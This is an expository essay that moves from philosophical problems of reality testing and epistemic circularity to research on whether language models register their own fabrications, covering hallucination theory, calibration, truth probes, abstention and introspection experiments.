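Suppose B checks each of her 100 judgements with a method that is right 90% of the time and whose mistakes are independent of hers. Among the experiences to which she gave 95%, the check will classify 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86% as real. Among those to which she gave 20%, it will classify 26% as real. She will seem miscalibrated even though she isn't, and if she adjusts her confidence to match the check, her calibration will get worse. Now suppose the check makes the same mistakes she does, so that it repeats her verdicts. It will confirm everything she called real and nothing she called unreal, so she will conclude that she should have been completely certain all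 along, however often she was wrong.

So B needs to know how good her check is, and apparently she would need another check to find out. Sextus Empiricus raised this difficulty in the *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*. He used "criterion" to mean a standard for telling what is true, not a level of evidence as in the threshold model. People disagree about whether such a standard exists. To settle the disagreement, they would need an accepted standard, but they can't have one until they settle the disagreement.

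Roderick Chisholm, who made this problem of the criterion famous again in the twentieth century, put it as two questions: what do we know, and how do we decide whether we know something? We seem to need an answer to each before we can answer the other. "Methodists" begin with a standard and accept whatever passes it. "Particularists" begin with things they take themselves to know and look for a standard that fits them. Sceptics say we can't begin at all. According to *Epistemology, Circularity in*, Chisholm counted Reid and Moore as particularists because they thought a philosopher's standard must be mistaken if it implies that we don't know there are other people.

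Particularism seems the more sensible way to begin. A methodist has to choose a standard without looking at any examples, so it is unclear why anyone should trust the choice. Scientists who study reality testing are also particularists in practice, since they assume the experimenter knows whether a tone was played. But a particularist assumes part of what the sceptic questions, and Chisholm admitted his own solution begged the question.

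William Alston similarly held that the only way to justify believing that a basic source of belief is reliable, such as perception, memory, introspection or reasoning, is to use premises that come from that same source. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* uses his term "epistemically circular" for such arguments. For example, someone might argue that perception is reliable by listing its successes: on Monday I seemed to see a kettle and there was a kettle, on Tuesday I seemed to hear a dog and there was a dog, and so on. This isn't circular in the usual sense, because the reliability of perception isn't one of the premises, but the person knows that there was a kettle only because they saw it.

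Alston at first thought that such an argument could still work. If perception is reliable, then the premises are justified, and they support the conclusion. But a fortune teller can say the same about her crystal ball. If it is reliable, then a list of its successes, each confirmed by the ball, shows that it is. Alston later found it intolerable to rely on an "if" that she could use just as well.

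He did think that perception has an extra point in its favour, which, as Internet Infidels explains, he called "significant self-support". We use perception to predict and control events to a remarkable degree, and although we need perception to see that our predictions come true, not every way of forming beliefs can support itself like this. This seems right, because perception could have failed by its own standards. If kettles had regularly vanished when people reached for them, people would have found out by looking and touching. The success of our predictions is therefore some evidence that perception is reliable, even though we use perception to check them.

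### Testing colour vision with colour vision

Reliabilism may make self-certification even easier than Alston did. *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* discusses Jonathan Vogel's example of Roxanne, a driver whose fuel gauge is reliable, although she has never checked it. When she sees that it reads "full", she comes to believe that the tank is full. If a belief is justified whenever a reliable process produces it, this belief is justified, and so is her belief about what the gauge reads. *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification* (Cohen 2010) gives a version that applies to dogmatists too. A woman who has no idea whether her colour vision works asks someone to hold up coloured cards, and reasons as follows.

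1. This card looks red.
2. This card is red.
3. So my colour vision worked this time.
4. It also worked for every other card.
5. So my colour vision is reliable.

Philosophers call this reasoning bootstrapping. Dogmatists say that the card's looking red justifies her belief that it is red, and reliabilists agree if her vision is reliable. The remaining steps use only ordinary logic and induction. Yet she doesn't seem to have learned that her colour vision is reliable.

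Could they just accept that she has? Cohen points out that she knew before she started that each card would count as a success. If red things had always looked green to her, she would have got the same perfect result, so the likelihood ratio is 1, as it was for the perfect simulation. (He allows that she learns a little, since the colours might have flickered.)

Vogel himself answered that nobody can use a rule to show that it is reliable. On this view, the woman may conclude that she made no mistakes but not that her vision is reliable. Cohen replies by imagining an oracle who tells her that her colour vision is reliable if it ever works ten times in a row. After her perfect score, she can deduce that it is reliable. If Vogel's ban applies to this deduction, he has to give up closure, as Dretske did. If the ban applies only to induction, the absurd reasoning succeeds. It is also strange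 that she may use her eyes to establish their perfect record but may not conclude anything from that record.

Jonathan Weisberg proposed that evidence can't support a conclusion through an intermediate step unless it also supports that conclusion without the step. A card's looking red is no evidence that anyone's vision is working, so the reasoning fails. Cohen thinks this leads to the same dilemma. Weisberg's proposal would also allow the woman to know that the card looks red and that it is red, but not that its apparent colour matches its real one.

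Cohen thinks that every step is correct but that together they add nothing. Before she looks, the woman can suppose that the card will look red. On that supposition she may infer that it will be red, so she already has some reason to believe that if it looks red, it is red. The same is true of every other colour, and when she looks, she learns only which colour it is. This explains why the test seems to accomplish nothing. But it also gives her a reason to trust her eyes before she has ever used them, and Cohen admits that this reason seems to come from nowhere. Critics object that supposing that a card looks red isn't the same as its looking red, and that only the actual experience can justify the belief.

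He doubts that his solution helps the usual reliabilist, who thinks a belief is justified by the process that produced it, not by a reason. Becker (2013), in *Why reliabilism does not permit easy knowledge*, argues that the problem comes from too crude an idea of what "reliable" means. One way to refine it would be to ask how well Roxanne's method of checking gauges would work on gauges in general. It declares every gauge accurate, including the broken ones, so it is a poor method even though it gives the right answer about hers. This seems a good reply for gauges and colour vision, where we can imagine some that work and some that don't. It is harder to apply to perception as a whole, because we have no set of working and broken perceptual systems to compare ours with.

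### What independent checks add

A woman who confuses red and green could test her judgement of coloured cards if someone wrote the name of each colour on the back. She would still be relying on her eyes, but people who confuse the two colours can usually read the word "green", so the test could show her that she was wrong. Checks on reality testing, like Leibniz's marks for telling real phenomena from imaginary ones, are most useful when they would fail for different reasons.

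Checking an experience with other people is often less useful than it seems, because they may make the same mistake. The moon looks larger near the horizon than overhead to almost everyone, so asking a friend will only confirm the error. A photograph shows that it is about the same size in both places. Similarly, an intern who thinks she felt her phone buzz can check its call log, because expecting a call may make her feel a buzz but will not add an entry to the log.

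Several independent sources can even show how accurate each of them is when nobody knows any of the right answers. Suppose that a woman's sight, her touch and a friend each report whether various objects are there. Assume that their mistakes are independent, and that each source is equally likely to be wrong about real and unreal objects. If two sources are right with probabilities p and q, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

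agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

This rearranges to

2 × agreement − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

Suppose sight and touch agree 86% of the time, sight and the friend 77%, and touch and the friend 74%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives the left-hand sides, 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. If p is the probability that sight is right, multiplying the two values that involve sight and dividing by the third gives (2p − 1)² = 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48 = 0.81. So 2p − 1 is 0.9, and sight is right 95% of the time. The same method gives 90% for touch and 80% for the friend.

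The woman gets these figures from agreement alone, but only by making two assumptions that agreement can't support. The first is that the sources are right more often than not. The square root of 0.81 could also be −0.9, which would mean that sight is right only 5% of the time. If touch were then right 10% of the time and the friend 20%, all three would agree exactly as often as before. The second is that their mistakes are independent. If she and her friend have eaten the same hallucinogenic mushrooms, they will tend to see similar things, and the calculation will overestimate the accuracy of her sight and her friend and underestimate that of her touch. She can discover this by adding a source that the mushrooms don't affect, such as a camera, but she should wait until they wear off before looking at the pictures.

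Foster and Vohra's survey describes a similar limit for forecasters. If one of several forecasters knows the true probabilities, some tests can identify that forecaster by comparing everyone's forecasts. But Olszewski and Sandroni showed that when none of them knows the probabilities, they can each produce false forecasts that pass.

All these checks would miss an error shared by every source. If a demon presents the same false scene to the woman's eyes, her hands, her friend and her camera, they will agree as often as before, and she will still calculate that her sight is 95% accurate. That figure will correctly measure how accurately she sees the demon's scene.

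Some errors have been almost as widespread without being permanent. For most of history, people thought the ground was still because it looked and felt still and everyone around them agreed. A steadily turning Earth looks and feels so much like a still one that none of this evidence revealed the motion. Astronomers worked out that the Earth was turning, and in 1851 Léon Foucault hung a long pendulum in Paris and let people watch the direction of its swing turn slowly, as it should on a rotating Earth. His test worked because the pendulum would behave differently on a still Earth, whereas a perfect demon, by definition, would leave no such difference to find.

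## Does a language model register when it is making something up?

A person who doubts what they see can look again, ask someone else or run a test, as Foucault did with his pendulum. A language model without tools such as web search can do none of these. It has only the text it receives and what training left in its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its responses. From these it computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation, and this process is the same whether the resulting sentence is true or false.

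Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. The model would very probably have given the right date for Einstein's birthday, which many documents mention. A reader could not have told from the wording which answer to trust.

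The comparison with people does not require models to be conscious. A thermostat registers the temperature without being conscious, and a model would register its fabrications in the same sense if its hidden states, the numerical activity inside it while it processes text, differed reliably between the false statements it produces and the true ones. It might still produce the false ones, because that difference might not affect its output.

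### Hallucination, confabulation or bullshit

Most people call these false statements hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues use the word for plausible falsehoods but note that these differ fundamentally from human perceptual experience. Charles Lullin seemed to see a carriage, whereas a model can output a wrong birthday without seeming to perceive anything.

Some writers prefer the term "confabulation", which describes how people with certain kinds of memory damage fill gaps with invented events without intending to deceive anyone. A man who has been in hospital for a month may say he was at work yesterday. The term fits the birthday example, where the model lacks a fact and produces something in its place. It fits less well when the model was trained on plenty of information about a subject and still gives a wrong answer.

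*ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), by Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, argues that "bullshit" describes a language model's output better than "hallucination" or "confabulation". The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word for what people say when they don't care whether it is true, unlike liars, who keep track of the truth in order to hide it. According to the paper, the other two words suggest that something goes wrong only when the output is false, whereas the model does the same thing every time, producing text that resembles what people write.

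Hicks and his co-authors are right that the same process produces a model's true and false statements, but that process can still leave different traces in each case. The same eyes and brain produce accurate and inaccurate perceptions, and people can sometimes tell which are which. If a model's hidden states carried information about truth, and its output depended on that information, it would be misleading to call the model indifferent to truth. Hicks and his co-authors could reply that using information about truth is not the same as caring about it. That seems correct, but it makes "bullshit" a claim about what models care about, and using the word then does little to help us detect models' errors.

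### Errors from perfect training text

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Some of that text is false, which explains some fabrications. But Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model would make errors even if every sentence in its training text were true. They prove this by comparing generating text with the easier task of sorting texts into valid and invalid.

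Imagine a tester who draws half of her texts from the same source as the training text, so that they are all valid, and picks the other half at random from all the plausible errors. She uses the model to sort them, accepting a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. The result is

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a text the model produces is an error.
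- err_iiv is the fraction of the tester's texts that she sorts wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V| is the number of valid texts.
- δ concerns the texts that the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. It is the difference between how often the model produces one of these and how often the source of the training text does.

Suppose the model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. One date is valid and 364 are errors, so the cut-off is 1/364. Every date's probability is just below the cut-off, so the tester rejects them all. She is right about every error and wrong about every valid text, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the cut-off, so δ is 0. The bound is therefore 2 × 1/2 − 1/364 − 0, or 99.7%. The model's real error rate, 364/365, is also 99.7%.

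The bound comes from the tester's two kinds of mistake. She draws each error with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model produces each one she wrongly accepts with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as often. Suppose the valid texts she wrongly rejects make up 30% of the source, and so 15% of her sample. The model must also put about 30% of its probability on texts below the cut-off, give or take δ. Valid texts below the cut-off can account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must go to errors.

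A model that always output "I don't know" would make no errors. If the source always gave the date, δ for that model would be 1, so the bound would not guarantee any errors. Pretraining tends to remove such a gap. If a model gave a group of texts 70% of its probability when they made up only 60% of the source, it could predict the training text better by making all of them slightly less likely. So by making δ small, pretraining makes errors unavoidable wherever valid and invalid texts look alike.

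In a simplified setting, a pretrained model's error rate on arbitrary facts is at least roughly the fraction of those facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This is based on Alan Turing's idea that if many items in a sample appear only once, there are probably many more that don't appear at all. Capitals of countries appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

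This is only a lower bound. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that books and articles are usually mentioned several times, yet models are notorious for inventing references. They suggest that a neural network is a worse place to store titles than a database.

The theorem is also consistent with fabrication leaving a trace. In the birthday example, "15 June" looks as definite as any true answer, but the pretrained model gives it a probability of only 1/365. The model's probabilities reflect its uncertainty, but the answer doesn't show it because the software picks a single date.

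### Grading that rewards guessing

After pretraining, developers train models further to give useful answers, and they could use this stage to teach models to abstain, for example by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues think that the usual way of grading models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so guessing is a better policy than abstaining even when the guess is very unlikely to be right. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

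OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last column below shows what they would score if each wrong answer subtracted a point.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |

o4-mini does slightly better on the usual measure, although it is wrong almost three times as often. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. With t at 75%, the penalty is 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, while one with a 70% chance loses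 0.2.

In a 2026 paper, researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with different penalties for errors. The models abstained more often when the penalty was higher. But when it was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better never to answer.

A model that is graded no worse for a wrong answer than for no answer should have a very low criterion for answering, but this need not reduce its sensitivity. So if this grading explains why models guess, they might guess constantly and still register which answers are guesses. How much it explains is uncertain, because Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is the best policy under this grading, but not that the grading caused today's models to guess.

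### Calibration before and after further training

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, provided the best-known early evidence that models register their own errors. On multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, the probabilities that the largest models gave to the options were well calibrated. For open questions, the researchers had a model propose an answer, asked it whether the answer was true, and recorded the probability it gave to "true". That probability separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, and did so better when the researchers first showed the model several other answers it had produced to the same question.

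In "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know", researchers also trained models to predict, before answering, how likely they were to get a question right. The predicted chance rose, as it should, when the prompt included a document containing the answer. This ability carried over only partly to new kinds of question, where the predictions were poorly calibrated.

Later training often makes calibration worse. Kalai and colleagues (2025) reprint OpenAI's graphs for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but much less so after reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for outputs that score well. Kadavath and colleagues had found a similar problem in a model trained on human feedback, but they largely fixed it by dividing the scores from which the model computes its probabilities by 2.5. On a question with two options, this turns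 a confidence of 95% into about 76%. It doesn't change how the answers to such questions rank by confidence, so the model, like judge C, only gave the wrong percentages.

(Kalai and colleagues write in 2026 that a model trained not to fabricate "should be poorly calibrated". They mean the calibration that δ measures. Such a model would say "I don't know" more often than its training text does, but its stated confidence could still be calibrated in the ordinary sense.)

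Their experiment with the four newer models suggests that useful information survives the later training. They had each model answer every question twice, and withheld the answer if the model judged its two attempts inconsistent. For GPT-5, right answers fell from 49% to 42%, but wrong answers fell from 44% to 14%. About four in five of the withheld answers were wrong. Inventions tend to vary from one attempt to the next, as the three birthdays did. The remaining wrong answers were mostly ones the model had given consistently, which repeating the question does little to expose.

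### Reading truth from hidden states

Researchers can also look for a signal inside the model. They run many true and false statements through it, record its hidden states, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the true statements from the false ones. The simplest probes take a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, much like the formula for judging whether a remembered event happened.

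In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on statements about some topics, such as cities and chemical elements, and tested them on a topic they had left out. The probes were right between 71% and 83% of the time, depending on the model. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then found that such probes failed on negated statements. A probe that tracked truth should reverse its answer when "Paris is in France" becomes "Paris is not in France", but one that responded to familiar word pairs, such as "Paris" and "France", might not.

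Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler showed in *Truth is Universal* (2024) that a language model's hidden states contain one pattern that follows truth in statements with and without "not", and another that reverses when a statement contains "not". Probes trained to detect truth from hidden states mix up the two patterns if they are trained only on statements without "not". A probe trained on both kinds classified simple statements correctly about 94% of the time. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark argued in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) that the signal isn't just how probable the text is, because probes trained to separate likely text from unlikely text did badly at separating true statements from false ones. When they added the pattern for truth to a model's hidden states, the model became more likely to label false statements as true, so the pattern affects the model's answers.

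These experiments are good evidence that models contain some information about truth. But the researchers wrote most of the false statements themselves. "Paris is in Japan", for example, conflicts with almost everything the model learned about Paris. When a model fabricates something, the false statement comes from what it learned, so it may not conflict with anything else it learned. A probe that is excellent at detecting falsehoods written by people could therefore still be poor at detecting the model's own.

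### Errors about familiar subjects

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested probes on statements that models had produced. Two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, completed 12,293 sentences about facts in the database Wikidata. A model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston may complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland". A model may also complete the same sentence about Barack Obama, who was born in Honolulu, with "Chicago", because the training text often mentions Obama and Chicago together.

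The researchers think this association can just as easily produce a true sentence, and their example is that Obama studied in Chicago. But he taught law there and studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, so it seems people can make this sort of mistake too.

To separate the two kinds of error, the researchers blocked information about the subject's name from reaching the end of the sentence and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as associated, like Obama's Chicago. If it was smaller, the answer depended little on the name, and they classed the error as unassociated, like Brenda Johnston's Portland. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

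They then tried to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the areas under the ROC curve for LLaMA. An area of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the detector uses | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention paid to the subject's name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
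| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The last row is the most revealing because page views come from outside the model. They measure only how famous each subject is, yet they detect unassociated errors nearly as well as the hidden states do. Much of what the probes detect may therefore be whether the model has learned about the subject, as Cheang and colleagues also conclude, and when it has, its wrong answers are hard to tell from correct ones.

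They also trained LLaMA to refuse when it would otherwise make an unassociated error. It then refused on 82% of new cases of that kind, but on only 28% of associated errors. It also refused on 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, so its refusals did not distinguish associated errors from correct answers. When they trained it to refuse on associated errors instead, it still refused on only 33% of them.

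The researchers' definition of the groups probably exaggerates the contrast. An error counted as associated only if it depended on the subject's name more than the average correct answer did, so it was likely to resemble a correct answer. Cheang and colleagues accept this for measurements of attention, but point out that the two groups are also alike in other ways, such as the hidden state at the last token. The score of 0.69 is also better than guessing, and because failing to find a signal does not show that there is none, a different probe or a larger model might do better still.

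Associated errors made up 16% of LLaMA's errors overall, but about 29% of its errors on the most popular subjects. People presumably ask about popular subjects like Obama more often than obscure ones like Brenda Johnston, so associated errors, which are the hardest to detect, may make up a larger share of the errors they see.

A familiar name may lead a language model to make up an answer. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a more capable model, handled questions about people. They found activity that favours declining to answer, which is on by default and is turned off by a recognised name. The model declined to say which sport an invented person plays, but when asked for a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he did not write. The researchers suggest that his name was familiar enough to turn off this activity,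 although the model had not learned which papers were his.

### Answering the unanswerable

A model can't answer some questions, however familiar the subject. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of questions. Some questions had no definite answer, some came with a passage that didn't contain the answer, and others needed several documents, one of which they had removed. They mixed these with questions that the models could answer.

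Before a model produces its first token, it has a score for every token it could begin with. The researchers took the highest score for any token that begins an answer and subtracted the highest for any that begins an abstention, such as "I don't know":

margin = best score for answering − best score for abstaining

A positive margin favours answering, and its sign matched what the models then did 97.6% of the time. The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, and it separated the two with an average ROC area of 0.81. But it was still positive on 27% of the unanswerable questions, with rates from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

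Nguyen and colleagues then looked for the components of each model that determine the margin, and found that about 5% of them mattered most. Those that push the model towards answering tend to act earlier, while those that push it towards abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the result. On one unanswerable question, the model Qwen 3.5 4B reached a margin of +3.25 even though the later components had lowered it.

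When the researchers strengthened the abstaining components, wrongly answered questions fell from about 30% to 20%, but the models also wrongly declined 42% of the answerable questions, up from 32%. This was much the same effect as moving the criterion. A small classifier trained on the separate contributions of these components made the right decision 81% of the time, 12 points more than the models' own margins, and wrongly declined only 13% of the answerable questions. So the models contained information about which questions they could answer, and lost some of it by adding the contributions into a single score.

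The classifier might have learned the style of the unanswerable questions, many of which ask about the future, but it also beat the margin by about 7 points on average on two sets of questions it had not been trained on. Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, so a model could have this signal and still say Obama was born in Chicago.

### Truth or familiarity

Researchers can separate a signal of truth from one of familiarity by comparing several answers to the same question, since the subject is equally familiar in all of them. Zorik Gekhman and colleagues did this in *Inside-Out* (2025). They had models produce up to 1,000 answers to each question, trained a probe to score the answers, and checked how often it ranked a right answer above a wrong one. The probe did considerably better than the models' own output probabilities. In some cases it ranked the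 right answer above all the wrong ones even though the model had not produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts and the researchers had to supply it.

Familiarity with the subject can't explain this result. The strength of the association between subject and answer probably can't explain all of it either, since the probe did better than the output probabilities. This is the best evidence that some probes track something close to truth. It is also compatible with what Cheang and colleagues found, because their probes had to judge one answer at a time across thousands of different questions. A sentence placing Obama's birth in Chicago may score as high as a true sentence about somebody else, but still score lower than the sentence that says Honolulu.

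However, a probe is limited by what the model learned in training. If nearly all the training text repeated the same mistake, the model would probably represent it in the same way as a fact, much as people once agreed that the Earth stood still. If the text never mentioned a person's birthday, the model's hidden states could favour the right date only by luck, and a probe could at most detect that the model has no information about the date.

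## Can a language model tell what it was given from what it produced?

A language model that invents a birthday early in a conversation may refer to the date again later. Whether the date came from the user or the model is a separate question from whether it is correct. If the model treats its own guess as something the user said, that can make the fabrication worse, because the model will seem to have better evidence for the date than it does.

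People usually have to rely on memory to tell whether something came from themselves or from elsewhere. A language model can use the conversation itself, which includes its own earlier words and markers showing whose turn each part belongs to.

### Supplied and self-made words

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapts a task that psychologists use with people. In each trial, the model is given either a pair of words and has to copy the second, or only the first word and has to produce the second itself. It then labels the second word as supplied or its own, and rates its confidence from 1 to 6. The researchers tested six models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families, whose parameters anyone can download.

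When the question came straight after the pair, every model recognised all the words it had generated, but a model that always answered "mine" would do equally well. Results for the supplied words varied much more. Llama 3.3 70B got 94% or 100% of them right, depending on how the researchers divided the task into messages, but Gemma 3 12B got only 48% in one version. Some errors arose in the copying, before the model judged where the word came from. In the other version, Gemma 3 12B wrote a different word on 63% of the trials where it should have copied one, and a model that does this is arguably right to call the word its own.

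In a second experiment, the models went through 10 or 20 pairs before answering any questions about origin. Without feedback, they answered "supplied" for an average of 76% of the supplied words and 62% of their own. This mostly reflects a bias towards answering "supplied". Most of the models had a sensitivity (d′) near zero, and one called all of its own words supplied in 376 of 400 conversations. Llama 3.3 70B was the exception, with a d′ of 2.0 after 10 pairs and 1.6 after 20. People who do similar tasks also tend to mistake words they imagined for words they saw, but they score well above chance.

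The models may have done so badly, even though the answer was in the text, because their own turns contained both kinds of word. They had to copy the supplied words, so to tell the two kinds apart they also needed to check whether a word appeared in the user's message. The researchers had also left the maximum text length at the software's default. If any conversation exceeded it, the early pairs would have been missing from the model's input.

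In half of the conversations, the researchers told the model whether each answer was right. With this feedback, average accuracy was 57% for both kinds of word, but the models reacted very differently. Gemma 3 12B began to give the wrong answer more often than the right one (its d′ was −0.95 with 10 pairs), so it had some information about origin but used it in the wrong direction. Llama 3.3 70B improved with 10 pairs, from a d′ of 2.0 to 2.3, but its wrong answers now usually came with more confidence than its right ones (its type 2 ROC area was 0.34). Yet among the supplied words, its confidence followed its accuracy better with feedback than without. The overall ROC area was low because Llama was more confident about one kind of word than the other, apparently the kind on which it made more mistakes.

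### Injecting a concept

Even a perfect score on the word pairs would not show that a model has access to its own hidden states, since a person could also get one by reading the transcript. Other researchers have tried to test for such access by computing a label for each sentence from a model's hidden states, showing the model some labelled examples, and having it predict the labels of new sentences. But Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that simple classifiers given only the input could predict some of these labels as well as the models did. Other labels reflected whether a sentence described something wrong, which a model can tell by reading it. When they replaced these with labels unrelated to meaning, the models did little better than they would have by always giving the more common answer.

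Lindsey (2026) avoided this problem in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* with a method called concept injection. A model processes text in a series of layers, each of which changes the hidden state and passes it on. Concept injection adds a pattern to the hidden state at one layer, and the pattern represents something the text didn't mention.

1. Lindsey gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread", records its hidden state at the chosen layer just before it replies, and subtracts the average for the same prompt with other words. What remains is a pattern of numbers that mostly reflects bread.
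2. In a new conversation, he tells the model that he can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on some trials.
3. He asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. On injection trials, he adds the pattern while the model reads this question and answers it: new hidden state = old hidden state + strength × pattern.
4. He counts a success only if the model gives a coherent answer, says that it detects a thought before it mentions bread, and then identifies the thought correctly.

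Adding the bread pattern makes a model inclined to talk about bread, so naming the concept is not surprising. The order in the last step matters because a model that had already written "bread" for no reason could infer from its own words that someone had interfered. If it says yes before mentioning bread, it can't have relied on that clue.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. It usually missed weak injections, while strong ones took over its answers. After an injection of "dust", for example, it described a faint speck of dust. Some failures were only partial, as when it wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The injections didn't make it answer yes to unrelated questions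 whose answer was no. But Lindsey warns that the model may have made up much of what it added about its injected thoughts, such as how they felt.

He also tested whether models confuse injected concepts with text. He injected a concept only while the model was reading an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to repeat the sentence or to say what word it was thinking about. Opus 4.1 could do both when the injection was moderately strong, so it did not always confuse the concept with the text. This too depended on the wording of the prompt. The Opus models did substantially worse when he removed an instruction to answer immediately.

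### Accepting a planted word

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing whether a model can tell what it produced. Users can write part of a model's reply, and the software then treats those words as the model's own. Lindsey showed Claude a sentence, asked for the word that came to mind, and filled in an unrelated answer such as "bread". He then asked whether Claude had meant to say that or had said it by accident. Claude usually called it an accident, which was reasonable, since it hadn't chosen the word.

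The model might have worked this out by rereading the sentence and judging that "bread" was an unlikely reply. To find out whether its earlier hidden states also mattered, Lindsey repeated the experiment but injected the bread pattern while the model was reading the sentence, before the planted word. Opus 4.1 then disowned the word less often, and sometimes invented a reason for having said it. Injecting a different concept didn't have this effect, and neither did injecting the bread pattern after the planted word, while the model was reading the question about it.

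So the model's answer depended partly on whether the word matched something in its earlier hidden states. The brain does something similar when it uses a copy of a movement command to recognise the effects of its own movements. In this case the match led to a wrong answer, because Lindsey had supplied both the word and the apparent sign that the model had intended it.

It is less clear that the model consulted an intention. The injection may have changed how it read the sentence, making "bread" a natural reply, as if the sentence had mentioned a bakery. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence, but it could do that while still treating the sentence as related to bread. He accepts that there is a spectrum between consulting an earlier plan and working out afresh what one would have said. The injection worked best slightly over halfway through the model and had little effect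 at the layer where Opus 4.1 was best at detecting injected thoughts, so the two abilities probably use different mechanisms.

### Noticing without naming

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injected-thought experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. With incoherent answers excluded, Qwen reported an injection on 54% of trials at its best layer and Llama on 32%, and neither reported one in the 80 trials without an injection. But neither model named the right concept on more than 14% of trials at any layer, and 75% of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple".

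Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened and then guess what it was. Three further experiments support this. Planting the right word earlier in the conversation helped the models name the concept more than it helped them notice the injection. When the researchers stopped injecting before Qwen began its answer, it noticed almost as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was at later layers. Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into its answers, while right ones came later, sometimes after more than 40 words, perhaps because the injection needed time to steer it away from guessing apples.

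Some of the "yes" answers were not detections. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received a thought as to say that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better settings, it reported on 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and on 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. But at the better settings it reported injected thoughts of its own more often than it made any of these other claims, so Lederman and Mahowald still conclude that it can introspect.

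### Injected thoughts and strange prompts

In Lindsey's main experiment, the injection is the only unusual event, so a model that could tell only that something was odd would give the same answers as one that could detect injections. Singh and colleagues separated the two possibilities by adding trials with a strange prompt and no injection. In the prompt, they told the model that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

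When the models could choose only between an injected thought and no intervention, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often classified the strange prompts as injected thoughts. This mistake is understandable, because the prompts did give the models a concept to focus on and neither answer was quite right. But the models did no better with a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama scored near chance and tended to choose the injected thought, while Qwen tended to report no intervention. Gemma 3 27B, which had largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two options, also failed with three.

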